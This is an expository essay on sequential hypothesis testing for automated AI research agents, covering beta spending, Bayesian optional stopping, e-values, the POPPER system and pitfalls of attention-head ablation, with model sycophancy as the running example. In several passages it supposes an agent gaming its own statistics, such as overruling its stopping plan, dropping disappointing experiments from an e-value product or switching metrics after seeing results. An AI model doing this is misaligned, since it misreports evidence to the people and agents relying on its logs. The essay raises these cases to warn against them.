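Two agents could follow the same O'Brien–Fleming-type plan with an alpha of 5%, but one with a maximum of 100 conversations per condition and the other with 500. If switching off the heads really lowers sycophancy by 10 points, the first agent has about 40% power and the second about 93%. If both write "refuted" whenever they fail to find support, the first will reject about 60% of true hypotheses like this one and the second about 7%, even though both have spent alpha correctly.

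In a passage reproduced in *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015), Neyman calls it "a little rash" to trust a hypothesis, such as "no effect", just because a test failed to reject it. He advises studying the test's power first.

### Spending beta

The agent needs a second error budget, for false refutations, if it is to refute a hypothesis early. Beta spending divides the permitted rate of false refutation among the looks, just as alpha spending divides the rate of false support. *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* (2023) describes the resulting design, with an upper limit for declaring an effect and a lower one for futility. At each look, the agent stops if the result crosses either limit and otherwise continues.

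Suppose the agent sets alpha at 5%, beta at 10% and the smallest effect of interest at 10 points. It plans 500 conversations per condition, with one early look after 200. At that look it may refute the hypothesis but not support it, so it saves all of alpha for the end. It spends beta in proportion to the sample collected, so at the early look, with 40% of the sample, it can use 4 of beta's 10 percentage points.

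If the true fall is 10 points, the fall observed after 200 conversations per condition has a standard error of about 5 points. The observed fall will be 1.3 points or less 4% of the time, so 1.3 points is the lower limit. The agent finds that the model agrees with false claims in 60% of conversations with the heads on and 59% with them off. This 1-point fall is below the limit, so the agent stops, saving 600 conversations, and rejects the claim that switching off the heads lowers the rate by at least 10 points. The whole plan would miss a true 10-point fall about 8.5% of the time, which is within the 10% allowed. The agent still has to check its auxiliary assumptions before it blames the hypothesis.

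An O'Brien–Fleming-type function would have let the agent spend only 0.9 percentage points of beta by this look. The limit would have been a rise in sycophancy of about 1.7 points, and the agent would have continued on the same data. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reports a similar contrast in a reanalysis of a trial for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It measured the effect by the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progresses or patients die in the two groups, with values below 1 favouring the new treatment. At the second look, the two plans led to different decisions on almost the same evidence. The O'Brien–Fleming-type plan would have stopped for futility above 0.88, and it continued because the observed ratio was 0.87. The Pocock-type plan had a limit of 0.85, and it stopped because the observed ratio was 0.88.

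### Conditional power

Another common futility rule uses conditional power, the probability that the experiment will end up supporting the hypothesis, given the data so far and an assumed true effect size. In the example, the agent needs a fall of about 5.1 points over all 500 conversations per condition. After a 1-point fall in the first 200, the fall in the remaining 300 must be at least 7.9 points.

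This will happen about 70% of the time if the true fall is 10 points, but about 4% of the time if it is only the 1 point seen so far. The agent could justify either continuing or stopping by choosing which fall to assume, so it must specify that assumption in advance.

A conditional power of 4% is a good reason to set the hypothesis aside, because the experiment will probably not produce support if the present trend continues. But it does not refute the hypothesis, because the calculation assumes that the true effect is small, which is the point in dispute.

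The conditional power of 70% is compatible with the refutation by beta spending. Conditional power assumes a true fall of 10 points but does not account for how unlikely the early result would then be, since a fall of 1 point or less would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Beta spending counts that improbability against the hypothesis. Its permitted errors include rejecting some true hypotheses that would have recovered by the end.

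An agent that gives up whenever the trend looks poor will wrongly abandon more true hypotheses than it planned. If it stopped this experiment after 200 conversations whenever conditional power under the trend was below 20%, it would abandon about 8% of hypotheses with a true 10-point fall at that look, and it would miss more at the final test. In simulated experiments with a target power of 80%, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that uncorrected stopping for futility left power much lower than the target. O'Brien–Fleming limits kept both error rates close to their targets and, with one early look, raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519.

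### Binding and non-binding rules

A binding futility rule requires the agent to stop once the result crosses the lower limit. Stopping there slightly reduces the chance of false support, because some experiments that would have succeeded by luck end early. The designer can therefore loosen the upper limit and still keep that chance at alpha. But if the agent then ignores the rule and continues, the chance of false support rises above alpha.

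With a non-binding rule, the designer sets the upper limit as if the futility rule did not exist, so the agent can continue past the lower limit without raising the rate of false support above alpha. Anderson's *gsDesign Technical Manual*, the guide to a widely used program for planning trials, says non-binding rules control false support in a way that regulators accept.

Non-binding rules are safer for an agent that may persuade itself to run one more batch. The example above uses a non-binding rule, since its final test for support is an ordinary 5% test with no adjustment for early stopping. An agent that ignores the lower limit does run conversations it would have avoided by stopping, and it should log the decision to continue so that a reader can see how often it overrules its own plan.

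### What the agent must fix in advance

CONSORT, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, says in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) that investigators should set out their methods for multiple looks in the trial protocol. An agent needs a similar record, dated before the first comparison:

1. the heads it will switch off and the smallest effect of interest;
2. the conversations, the scoring program and the rules for excluding answers;
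3. alpha and beta, and whether the test for support is one-sided;
4. the maximum number of conversations;
5. the times of the looks, or a spending function for each error;
6. whether the futility rule is binding, and the verdict if the budget runs out early.

If the agent changes its hypothesis midway, the error rate it fixed at the start no longer applies to the result. Suppose it finds no effect for its first set of heads and tries four more sets, each with new data and an alpha of 5%. If none of the five sets matters, the agent has a 23% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one does. Testing each set at 1% would keep that overall chance just below 5%. If the agent instead selects heads because they seemed to matter in conversations it has already scored, it needs new conversations to test that selection.

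Changing the smallest effect of interest after seeing the data can produce a false refutation. Suppose an experiment with 500 conversations per condition shows a fall of 8 points. This result supports an effect and is compatible with the original minimum of 10 points. If the agent then decides that only a fall of 15 points would have counted, the same data reject the hypothesis.

Changing the metric can raise the rate of false support even when the agent has an outside reason for the change, such as the release of a better scoring program. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* simulated trials that switched to a different main outcome partway through. The permitted rate of false support was 2.5%, but a test that did not correct for the switch reached about 6% in some cases, while a corrected test stayed close to 2.5%. An agent that switches because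 the new metric looks more favourable has a further problem, because it is choosing the metric by its result.

The agent can legitimately restart an experiment after repairing a faulty scoring program. But if it looks for faults only after disappointing results, every restart gives a false hypothesis another chance of support, so it should check for faults before it compares the two conditions.

The maximum sample is probably the hardest part of the plan to keep. When a result is promising but not significant, researchers often regard collecting more data as a legitimate way to increase power, as *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes. Suppose the agent has used all 5% of its alpha by 500 conversations per condition, narrowly misses significance, runs 500 more and tests everything at 5% again. By Pocock's figures, a plan of this kind can raise the rate of false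 support to about 8%. Alpha spending cannot correct for this because the agent has no alpha left. In *The Safe Logrank Test*, Ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) consider it a serious limitation of alpha spending that investigators can change when they look at the data but cannot extend a trial past its maximum.

Stopping an experiment before it reaches its planned sample size mainly raises beta, the chance of missing a real effect. If the agent's compute runs out at 200 conversations per condition, a final test at the 5% level has only about 64% power to detect a 10-point fall. Unless the result has crossed a planned lower limit, the agent should record it as inconclusive. An agent that cannot predict its budget, or expects to extend promising experiments, needs to start with a measure of evidence that allows for a changing sample size, such as an e-value.

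## The view that an agent may stop whenever the evidence suffices

An agent with fixed error rates has to choose its maximum sample in advance, and it loses its guarantee if it collects more. Many Bayesians consider this restriction unnecessary. Optional stopping means deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the data so far. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage defended it without reservation in 1963, advising that researchers may continue until they have settled the point, or "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience" (quoted in Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020, *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*).

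### The same data, whatever the reason for stopping

Suppose two agents each switch off the heads and score 20 conversations, in which the model resists the user 14 times and agrees six times. The first agent had planned to score 20 conversations, while the second had planned to stop once resisting answers outnumbered agreeing ones by eight, which happened at the twentieth. Both compare a sycophancy rate of 40% with one of 60%, as in Wald's test. A lead of eight makes the data 25.6 times as probable under the 40% rate as under the 60% rate. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, and an agent that began with even odds would now have odds of 25.6 to 1 in favour of 40%.

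To account for the stopping rule, an agent would multiply the probability of the data under each hypothesis by the probability of stopping at that point, given the data. The rule depends only on the data, so the second probability is the same under both hypotheses and cancels in the ratio. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) gives this as the reason that optional stopping leaves the odds unchanged.

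The agents' p-values do differ. If the heads were irrelevant, an agent that always scored 20 conversations would see 14 or more resisting answers 0.65% of the time. An agent that could wait indefinitely for resisting answers to lead by eight would see that happen 3.9% of the time.

*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) repeats and extends a simulation that the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used in 2014 to illustrate the Bayesian position. Rouder generated 20,000 experiments in which the true average was zero and 20,000 in which he drew it from a bell curve centred on zero. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until it had 25 observations. The odds remained accurate despite the optional stopping. Among experiments that ended at odds of 3.5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis had produced about 3.5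 times as many as the other.

### Why default priors cause trouble

Rouder's simulation drew its effects from the same prior he used to calculate the odds. De Heide and Grünwald object that researchers often use default priors that they chose for convenience or mathematical properties and do not really believe. They repeated the simulation with a popular default test, but fixed the true effect at one plausible value. The stated odds were slightly wrong with ten observations per experiment and much further off with optional stopping. Experiments that stopped early overstated the odds on average.

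In the running example, suppose that under the agent's default prior, switching off heads that matter lowers the rate to either 50% or 10%, with equal probability. The first three answers all resist the user. The probability of this is 0.427 if the heads matter, given that prior, and 0.064 if they are irrelevant, so the agent reports odds of 6.7 to 1 that the heads matter and stops. If heads that matter always lower the rate to 50%, the correct odds are only 2 to 1. Under the agent's prior, a short lucky run counts as evidence of a huge effect, and an agent that stops early will often stop on such a run.

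De Heide and Grünwald suggest testing whether someone believes a prior by asking whether they would bet on it. One standard prior for a coin's probability of landing heads makes a value within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as a value between 0.49 and 0.51. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused the bet, though all were willing to use the prior.

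Some default priors also depend on the design of the experiment. In one common method for measuring how fertiliser affects crop growth, the prior changes with the number of pots and the dose each receives. A researcher who planned 40 pots but looks at the results after 23 has no clear prior to use, so even the claim that the stopping rule makes no difference fails. An AI agent that takes its prior from a statistics package has the same problem.

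### Three meanings of "handling optional stopping"

Hendriksen and colleagues show that people on the two sides often mean different things when they say that a method can handle optional stopping:

| Meaning | What it promises | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The same data give the same odds under any stopping rule | The prior does not depend on the design or the stopping rule |
| Calibration | Starting from even odds, results that end at 10 to 1 come from the favoured hypothesis ten times as often as from the other | Effects of each size occur as often as the prior assumes |
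| Error control | If there is no effect, the Bayes factor has at most a chance of alpha of ever reaching 1/alpha | "No effect" specifies the exact probability of every result, or the prior has a special form |

Both sides accept all three results, which are theorems, but they disagree about whether the conditions in the last column hold in practice. Hendriksen and colleagues think that the first two properties may be enough for exploratory work, but that most researchers will want error control when much depends on the decision. An agent choosing its next experiment is exploring, so it can use Bayesian odds and stop when it likes. Much more depends on whether it writes "refuted" in a log that other agents rely on, so most researchers would want error control for that decision.

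An ordinary Bayes factor may not give the agent error control. When the agent compares conversations with the heads on and off, the hypothesis that the heads are irrelevant implies that the two rates are equal but doesn't specify their value. The agent then needs a measure of evidence that is valid whatever that shared rate is.

### E-values as bets

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, explain it as the wealth of someone who starts with $1 and bets against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so large winnings are evidence against it.

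In the running example, the agent can bet against "the heads are irrelevant" using pairs of conversations, one with the heads on and one with them off. Let D be 1 if the model agrees with the user only when the heads are on, −1 if it agrees only when they are off, and 0 if it behaves the same way in both. The agent stakes a fraction λ of its wealth on each pair, so after n pairs its wealth is

> E = (1 + λD₁) × (1 + λD₂) × … × (1 + λDₙ)

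With λ at 0.2, each pair multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.2, 0.8 or 1. If the heads are irrelevant, D is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the sycophancy rate, so the average multiplier is 1.

The agent may declare support when its wealth reaches 1/alpha, which is $20 for an alpha of 5%. The guarantee comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes Ville's inequality as a sequential extension of Markov's inequality, and the proof is short:

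1. Suppose the agent stops betting when its wealth reaches $20, or after some maximum number of pairs. Each bet is fair given everything that came before, so no choice of when to stop can raise its average final wealth above $1.
2. Let q be the probability that it reaches $20. In those cases it ends with at least $20, and otherwise with at least nothing, so its average final wealth is at least 20q.
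3. Therefore 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. This holds for any maximum, so it also holds if the agent never sets one.

The limit can be exact, as it is for the agent that waited for a lead of eight. Its ratio of 25.6 is an e-value, so the limit is 1/25.6, or 3.9%, which is exactly the agent's chance of ever getting that lead if the heads are irrelevant.

The agent must choose λ for each pair before scoring it, although it may use earlier results to do so. A poor choice slows the growth of the agent's wealth but does not raise the chance of false support. This answers de Heide and Grünwald's worry about default priors, because a wrong guess about the size of the effect now only increases the number of conversations the agent needs.

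An agent can also multiply e-values from successive experiments, which amounts to betting its winnings from one on the next. Three experiments with e-values of 4, 0.8 and 7 give a product of 22.4, which is enough for support at the 5% level. The agent is allowed to run the third experiment because the first two looked promising, whereas alpha spending does not allow this once the planned sample is complete. But the agent must include disappointing experiments in the product, and all the experiments must test the same claim. If several agents run overlapping experiments at the same time, they should average their e-values, because an average remains valid however the experiments depend on each other.

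### What the freedom costs

Sokolova and Sokolov simulated 50,000 trials with a real effect and 50,000 without one. Each had up to 200 patients in each group and 20 equally spaced looks at the data. The treatment raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, and each valid method had to keep false positives to 2.5%:

| Method | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Group sequential, O'Brien–Fleming type | 2.5% | 86.1% |
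| E-value | 1.2% | 72.3% |
| Bayesian, with a threshold adjusted for 20 looks | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary test repeated at every look | 14.8% | 93.3% |

Using the e-value therefore reduced power by about 14 percentage points. The loss depends strongly on the size of the effect. With five looks, the e-value had 26% power to detect a rise from 30% to 40%, compared with 55% for the group sequential test. For a rise from 10% to 30%, the e-value had 98% power and the group sequential test had nearly 100%. Power also depends on the stake, λ. In the main simulation the best λ was about 0.31, and an overcautious λ of 0.10 reduced power to 12%.

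Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the advantage reverses when investigators analyse the data after every pair of patients, with power of 75% for the e-value and 10% for the group sequential test. This result is doubtful. The group sequential test gave false positives 4.3% of the time in that simulation, although its limits should have kept them to 2.5%. In an idealised trial with continuous data, O'Brien–Fleming limits would still have a power of about 86%. The low power in the simulation probably comes from applying a large-sample test to the first few patients. E-values are therefore worth using despite their usually lower power when an agent can't predict how much data it will collect, but frequent analyses alone are a weak reason to prefer them.

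### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an AI system around e-values and named it POPPER. A user gives it a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system. It then works in rounds:

1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis, states a "no effect" claim for it, and criticises and revises its own proposal. It sees the earlier tests and their p-values, but only the table and column names of the data it has not used.
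2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores how strongly the falsity of the main hypothesis would imply the "no effect" claim. POPPER discards proposals that score too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis in Python, corrects errors and returns a p-value.
4. A program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the running total. POPPER stops when the total reaches 1/alpha or it has used up its permitted number of tests.

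Huang and colleagues prove that this limits the probability of false support to alpha under three assumptions. First, if the main hypothesis is false, every "no effect" claim that POPPER tests must be true. Second, each e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything the agents have already seen, which requires them to choose the test before seeing its data. Third, the decision to stop may depend only on data they have already used.

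The second assumption also requires the agents' training to be independent of the data. That is doubtful for public databases, because a language model's training data probably includes papers that analyse them. An agent that ablates attention heads creates new data, so it can meet the condition more easily.

The conversion formula is

> e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

If there is no effect, the probability that a valid p-value is at most t is no more than t, so the average of e is at most 1. With κ at 0.5, the formula becomes e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, and one of 0.05 multiplies it by only 2.2. This is consistent with Bayarri and colleagues' finding that, under reasonable assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5.

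### The ZAP70 example and its missing round

Huang and colleagues report these results for ZAP70. The e-values in the fourth column follow from the formula with κ = 0.5, the value implied by the first round.

| Round | What POPPER tested | p-value | E-value | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the ZAP70 protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70's activity across tissues matches that of genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
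| 3 | Whether inherited variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway | none | none | none |
| 4 | Whether rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits related to interleukin-2 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third round produced no p-value. If POPPER had left it out, the final product would be 2.67 × 23.1, or about 61.5. The published 30.78 is half of that, so the calculation must have counted the unfinished round as 0.5, the e-value for a p-value of 1. This conflicts with the published algorithm, which leaves failed experiments out of the product. Both results exceed the threshold of 10, so the verdict is the same.

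Counting a failure as 0.5 is the safer choice, since the formula can never give less. Leaving failures out is valid only if they are unrelated to the results. Suppose an agent labeled every experiment with an e-value below 1 a failure and left it out. With κ at 0.5, its total would grow by an average of 25% per experiment even if there were no effect. An agent that gives up more readily on disappointing analyses would have a milder version of this problem.

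The example may also violate the first assumption. Two genes that are both active in immune cells can show matching activity across tissues even if neither regulates the other. The second round's "no effect" claim could therefore be false even if ZAP70 has no influence on interleukin-2.

### How well POPPER works

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune protein. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. Alpha was 10%, and the underlying model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table, each cell gives the results for DiscoveryBench, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma in that order:

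| Method | False support | Power |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10%, 8%, 9% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13%, 34%, 30% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31%, 26%, 17% | 74%, 80%, 65% |
| Self-Refine, which writes code and revises it | 12%, 10%, 7% | 48%, 18%, 7% |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and code | 8%, 0%, 0% | 38%, 1%, 2% |

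Fisher's method for combining p-values assumes that they are independent and does not allow for optional stopping. Replacing it with e-values brought false support down to about the permitted level. Removing the relevance checker raised false support on the interleukin-2 set from 8% to 34%, so the guarantee depends as much on a language model's judgement as on Ville's inequality. When Huang and colleagues used the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same statistics, false support on that set reached 78%.

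Shuffling the data may also make the test too easy. It destroys the background connections in real data that would mislead POPPER about a false hypothesis, such as those among genes active in the same cells.

POPPER worked about ten times as fast as nine biologists and statisticians who tested 18 of the interleukin-2 hypotheses between them. Its error rates did not differ significantly from theirs, but the comparison was so small that it could have missed a large difference. Fa and Culjak take POPPER as evidence that agents can try to refute claims instead of building stories around them, though they note that it works only with existing databases.

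To find out why POPPER fails, Huang and colleagues had a language model classify 128 failed runs and checked 30 of its labels themselves. In 36% of the runs, the agent had misinterpreted a p-value. In 28% it had chosen ineffective tests, and in 17% a test did not follow from the hypothesis. Another 9% contained faulty analyses that seemed to run correctly. In one false positive, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in one type of white blood cell, and returned a tiny p-value. POPPER converted this p-value correctly, but the test had no bearing on the hypothesis.

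### Unvalidated is not refuted

POPPER is designed to refute "no effect" rather than the user's hypothesis. It outputs 1 (validated) if the evidence reaches the threshold and 0 (unvalidated) if the tests run out first. In the three sets, 36%, 42% and 41% of the true hypotheses got a 0, so an agent that recorded every 0 as a refutation would have a beta of around 40%.

The agent also cannot treat the reciprocal of a low total as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Five experiments with p-values of 1 would give a total of 0.03, whose reciprocal is 32, but five useless experiments could produce the same p-values. The reciprocal is also an e-value only when both hypotheses specify exact probabilities, as in Wald's test.

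To refute the hypothesis, an agent also needs the opposite of POPPER's first assumption, namely that if the hypothesis is true, the experiment will show an effect of at least a certain size. ZAP70 could regulate interleukin-2 without binding to any protein in the pathway, so the first round's p-value of 1 is not evidence against the hypothesis. This is another instance of Duhem's problem, which POPPER avoids by never declaring a hypothesis refuted.

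### A second bet, against the hypothesis

The agent can fill the gap by placing a second bet, against the claim that switching the heads off lowers the rate by at least 10 points. Sokolova and Sokolov use this construction to stop trials of treatments that do too little. With the same pairs of conversations as before, the agent's wealth from the second bet is

> R = (1 + λ(0.10 − D₁)) × (1 + λ(0.10 − D₂)) × … × (1 + λ(0.10 − Dₙ))

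With λ at 0.2, a pair multiplies this wealth by 0.82 if the model agrees only with the heads on, by 1.22 if it agrees only with them off, and by 1.02 if it behaves the same way in both. If the true fall is 10 points, D averages 0.10 and the average multiplier is 1; a larger fall brings the average below 1. R is therefore an e-value for the hypothesis itself, and by Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, R has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The agent can check R after every pair and stop at any point, and beta will still be at most 5% as long as the auxiliary assumptions hold.

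Take the earlier result with 500 conversations per condition and rates of 60% and 58%. Suppose the model agrees only with the heads on in 126 pairs, only with them off in 116, and behaves the same way in the other 258. Then R is 0.82¹²⁶ × 1.22¹¹⁶ × 1.02²⁵⁸, or about 24. The other rows below assume the mix of pairs that independent conversations would give on average, and E is the first bet, against "the heads are irrelevant":

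| Pairs | Rate, heads on and off | E | R | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% and 50% | 1.7 | 0.6 | Inconclusive |
| 125 | 60% and 40% | 42 | 0.02 | The heads have an effect |
| 500 | 60% and 58% | 0.05 | 24 | The fall is less than 10 points |
| 2,000 | 60% and 56% | 0.02 | 98 | The fall is less than 10 points |

An ordinary test finds a significant effect in the last row, but E is tiny because a stake of 0.2 is too large for a 4-point effect. The agent still reaches the right verdict, since R rules out the fall its hypothesis predicted.

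The second bet needs more data than a single planned test to reach the same power. If the heads are irrelevant, R reaches 20 within 500 pairs about 86% of the time, whereas the fixed test described earlier rules out a 10-point fall about 94% of the time. To match 94%, the agent must allow up to roughly 700 pairs, although it would stop after fewer than 300 on average. Sokolova and Sokolov found a larger gap in a harder case. When the true effect was 3 points and the minimum was 10, the second bet ruled out the minimum in only 54% of trials with up to 300 patients in each group, even with an error limit of 10%.

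Falls between zero and 10 points are harder still. If the true fall is 5 points, both bets hardly grow with a stake of 0.2, and the agent could run thousands of conversations without reaching a verdict. With a stake of 0.1, both would typically reach 20 after about 1,200 pairs. An agent that doesn't know which stake will work can put half its dollar on each and add up the results. It will then have at least half of what the better stake alone would have earned.

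An agent could use the two bets as follows:

1. Before the first pair, it fixes the heads, the smallest effect of interest, both error limits and the rule for choosing stakes.
2. If R reaches 1/beta, it checks the auxiliary assumptions, and records the hypothesis as refuted only if they hold. If E has also reached its limit, it adds that the heads have a smaller effect than predicted.
3. If only E reaches 1/alpha, it records support for some effect. To show that the fall is at least 10 points, it would need a third bet, against every smaller fall.
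4. If it runs out of budget first, it records the result as inconclusive and logs both totals, so that another agent can continue from them.

If a check in step 2 fails, the agent should discard both totals and start again with new conversations. It should run the same checks when E reaches its limit, so it does not discard only unwelcome results.

An agent that has only p-values can still build the second bet. It calculates a p-value for "the fall is at least 10 points" and applies POPPER's formula. For the 500-pair result, that p-value is about 0.005, which gives an e-value of 7, compared with 24 from direct betting. The agent would need another experiment to reach an e-value of 20.

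*E-valuator* applies sequential tests to the agents themselves. It uses scores for each step of a run to test whether the run will fail, and can end likely failures early while limiting the rate of false alarms.

### Many hypotheses in one log

A limit on beta for each hypothesis does not limit the share of "refuted" entries that are wrong. Huang and colleagues raise the same problem for support. If every hypothesis given to POPPER were false, every one it validated would be a mistake. They suggest e-BH, a procedure that limits the expected share of false entries in a list. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values for this purpose in automated searches for misbehaviour by AI models.

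The procedure works equally well for refutations. Suppose a log holds 50 hypotheses, each with an R, and its users will accept that on average 10% of the refuted entries are wrong. The agent sorts the hypotheses by R and finds the largest k for which the top k all have an R of at least 50/(0.10 × k). If 20 hypotheses have an R of 25 or more, it can record all 20 as refuted. If it refutes only one, that hypothesis needs an R of at least 500. The Bayesian threshold also limited the share of wrong refutations, but it relied on well-calibrated priors, whereas e-BH needs only valid e-values.

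## Did the hypothesis fail, or the experiment? Evidence from inside language models

E-values, like every other statistical method described so far, limit errors only if the auxiliary assumptions hold. When these assumptions fail in experiments on language models, the failure can hide a real effect or create a false one. Most of the evidence comes from case studies in which researchers looked for faults, so it shows which faults occur and how much they can distort a result, but not how often ablations are faulty.

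### Faults in the code, the score and the choice of ablation

An agent's ablation code can look correct and still switch off the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads in 12 layers. Each layer places the outputs of its twelve heads side by side, and a matrix then mixes them. The program set a head-sized slice of the mixed result to zero. That slice held contributions from all twelve heads, so the program removed a little of each head's output without switching off any head.

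Huang corrected this by zeroing the head's slice before the mixing. On a word-copying task, the effects of the 144 heads under the two methods correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In another model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

This bug can make an agent conclude that a head matters when it doesn't, or the reverse. A careless check would miss the bug, because an agent that read back the slice it had overwritten would find zeros, as expected. The agent has to read the heads' outputs before the mixing to discover that the heads were still active.

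An ablation can also have an effect that the score doesn't show. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying questions right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. In both cases, the probability the model gives to the right word can still change. A sycophancy rate of 60% has room to fall, but if the model already failed nearly all the questions in the agent's check for general damage, its accuracy on them would barely change however much damage the ablation did.

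The agent must also choose what to replace a head's normal output with. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. The choice matters most when researchers test a circuit, a small part of a model that supposedly performs a task, by replacing everything outside it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally takes the replacements from an altered prompt. When it used averages instead, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation scored zero, while a similar circuit in another model still scored 92%.

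*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits worked slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. It vanished under zero ablation, and reversed in two models. An agent that used only one kind of ablation could have recorded whichever result it got as a fact about the model.

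### Self-repair

A correct ablation can leave behaviour intact even if the hypothesis is true, because later parts of the model may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how later layers compensate when an attention layer's output is replaced. The study used a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. The researchers first measured how much each attention layer directly added to the logit of the model's answer (the score that the model turns into a probability). Then they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. If nothing else had changed, the logit would have fallen by the layer's direct contribution. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers offset about 70% of that fall. Another attention layer contributed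 more, and later layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less.

The developers had trained this model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, so training with missing parts could not explain the result. McGrath and colleagues warned against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing for individual heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. On average the repair was incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

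Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation. These models divide their internal activity by its overall size, and removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Some neurons also cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

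They also thought that incomplete repair did limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out. This helps less when an agent tests for a fixed minimum effect. Suppose the heads in the running example account for 20 points of sycophancy, but the rest of the model compensates for 70% of the loss. The rate then falls by only 6 points. The test would wrongly rule out a 10-point fall about 36% of the time with 500 conversations per condition, and about 82% of the time with 2,000, because with more data the agent measures the reduced effect more precisely. The 70% figure comes from logits in one model, so repair could hide more or less of a change in sycophancy rate.

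Some experiments show even smaller effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In each of several models, the researchers ablated the five heads that did this most clearly. This removed between 3.6% (GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the model's gain from repetition in the text, with the second-smallest loss in GPT-2-medium (4.7%). In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a community of 443 heads removed 97.1% of the gain, compared with 2.9% for an equally large set of other heads. An agent that tested only the five clearest heads in GPT-2-large would have seen almost no effect. Other heads may already have been doing the same job, or they may have compensated after the ablation, and the five-head test cannot distinguish these explanations.

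### Finding the backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to find the parts that take over when others are removed in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They tested it on the well-documented mechanism that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three "name-mover" heads help copy the right name, Mary, to the output, and earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. The logit for "Mary" normally exceeds that for "John" by 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowers this margin only to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

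The method, CoAx, needs a set of heads to start from, here the three name movers:

1. Remove each other head from the intact model, one at a time, and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the starting set, then again remove each other head in turn, and measure the further change.
3. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 2.

A dormant backup has little effect in step 1 but a large effect in step 2, while an irrelevant head has little effect in either step. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one by one in the intact model cannot always distinguish the two.

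They score each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. CoAx reached 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation and 0.67 for the best of the other methods that use only the intact model. They also tried 16 wrong sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the right set. Starting from these sets gave an AUC of 0.40, so finding the backups depended on removing the right heads.

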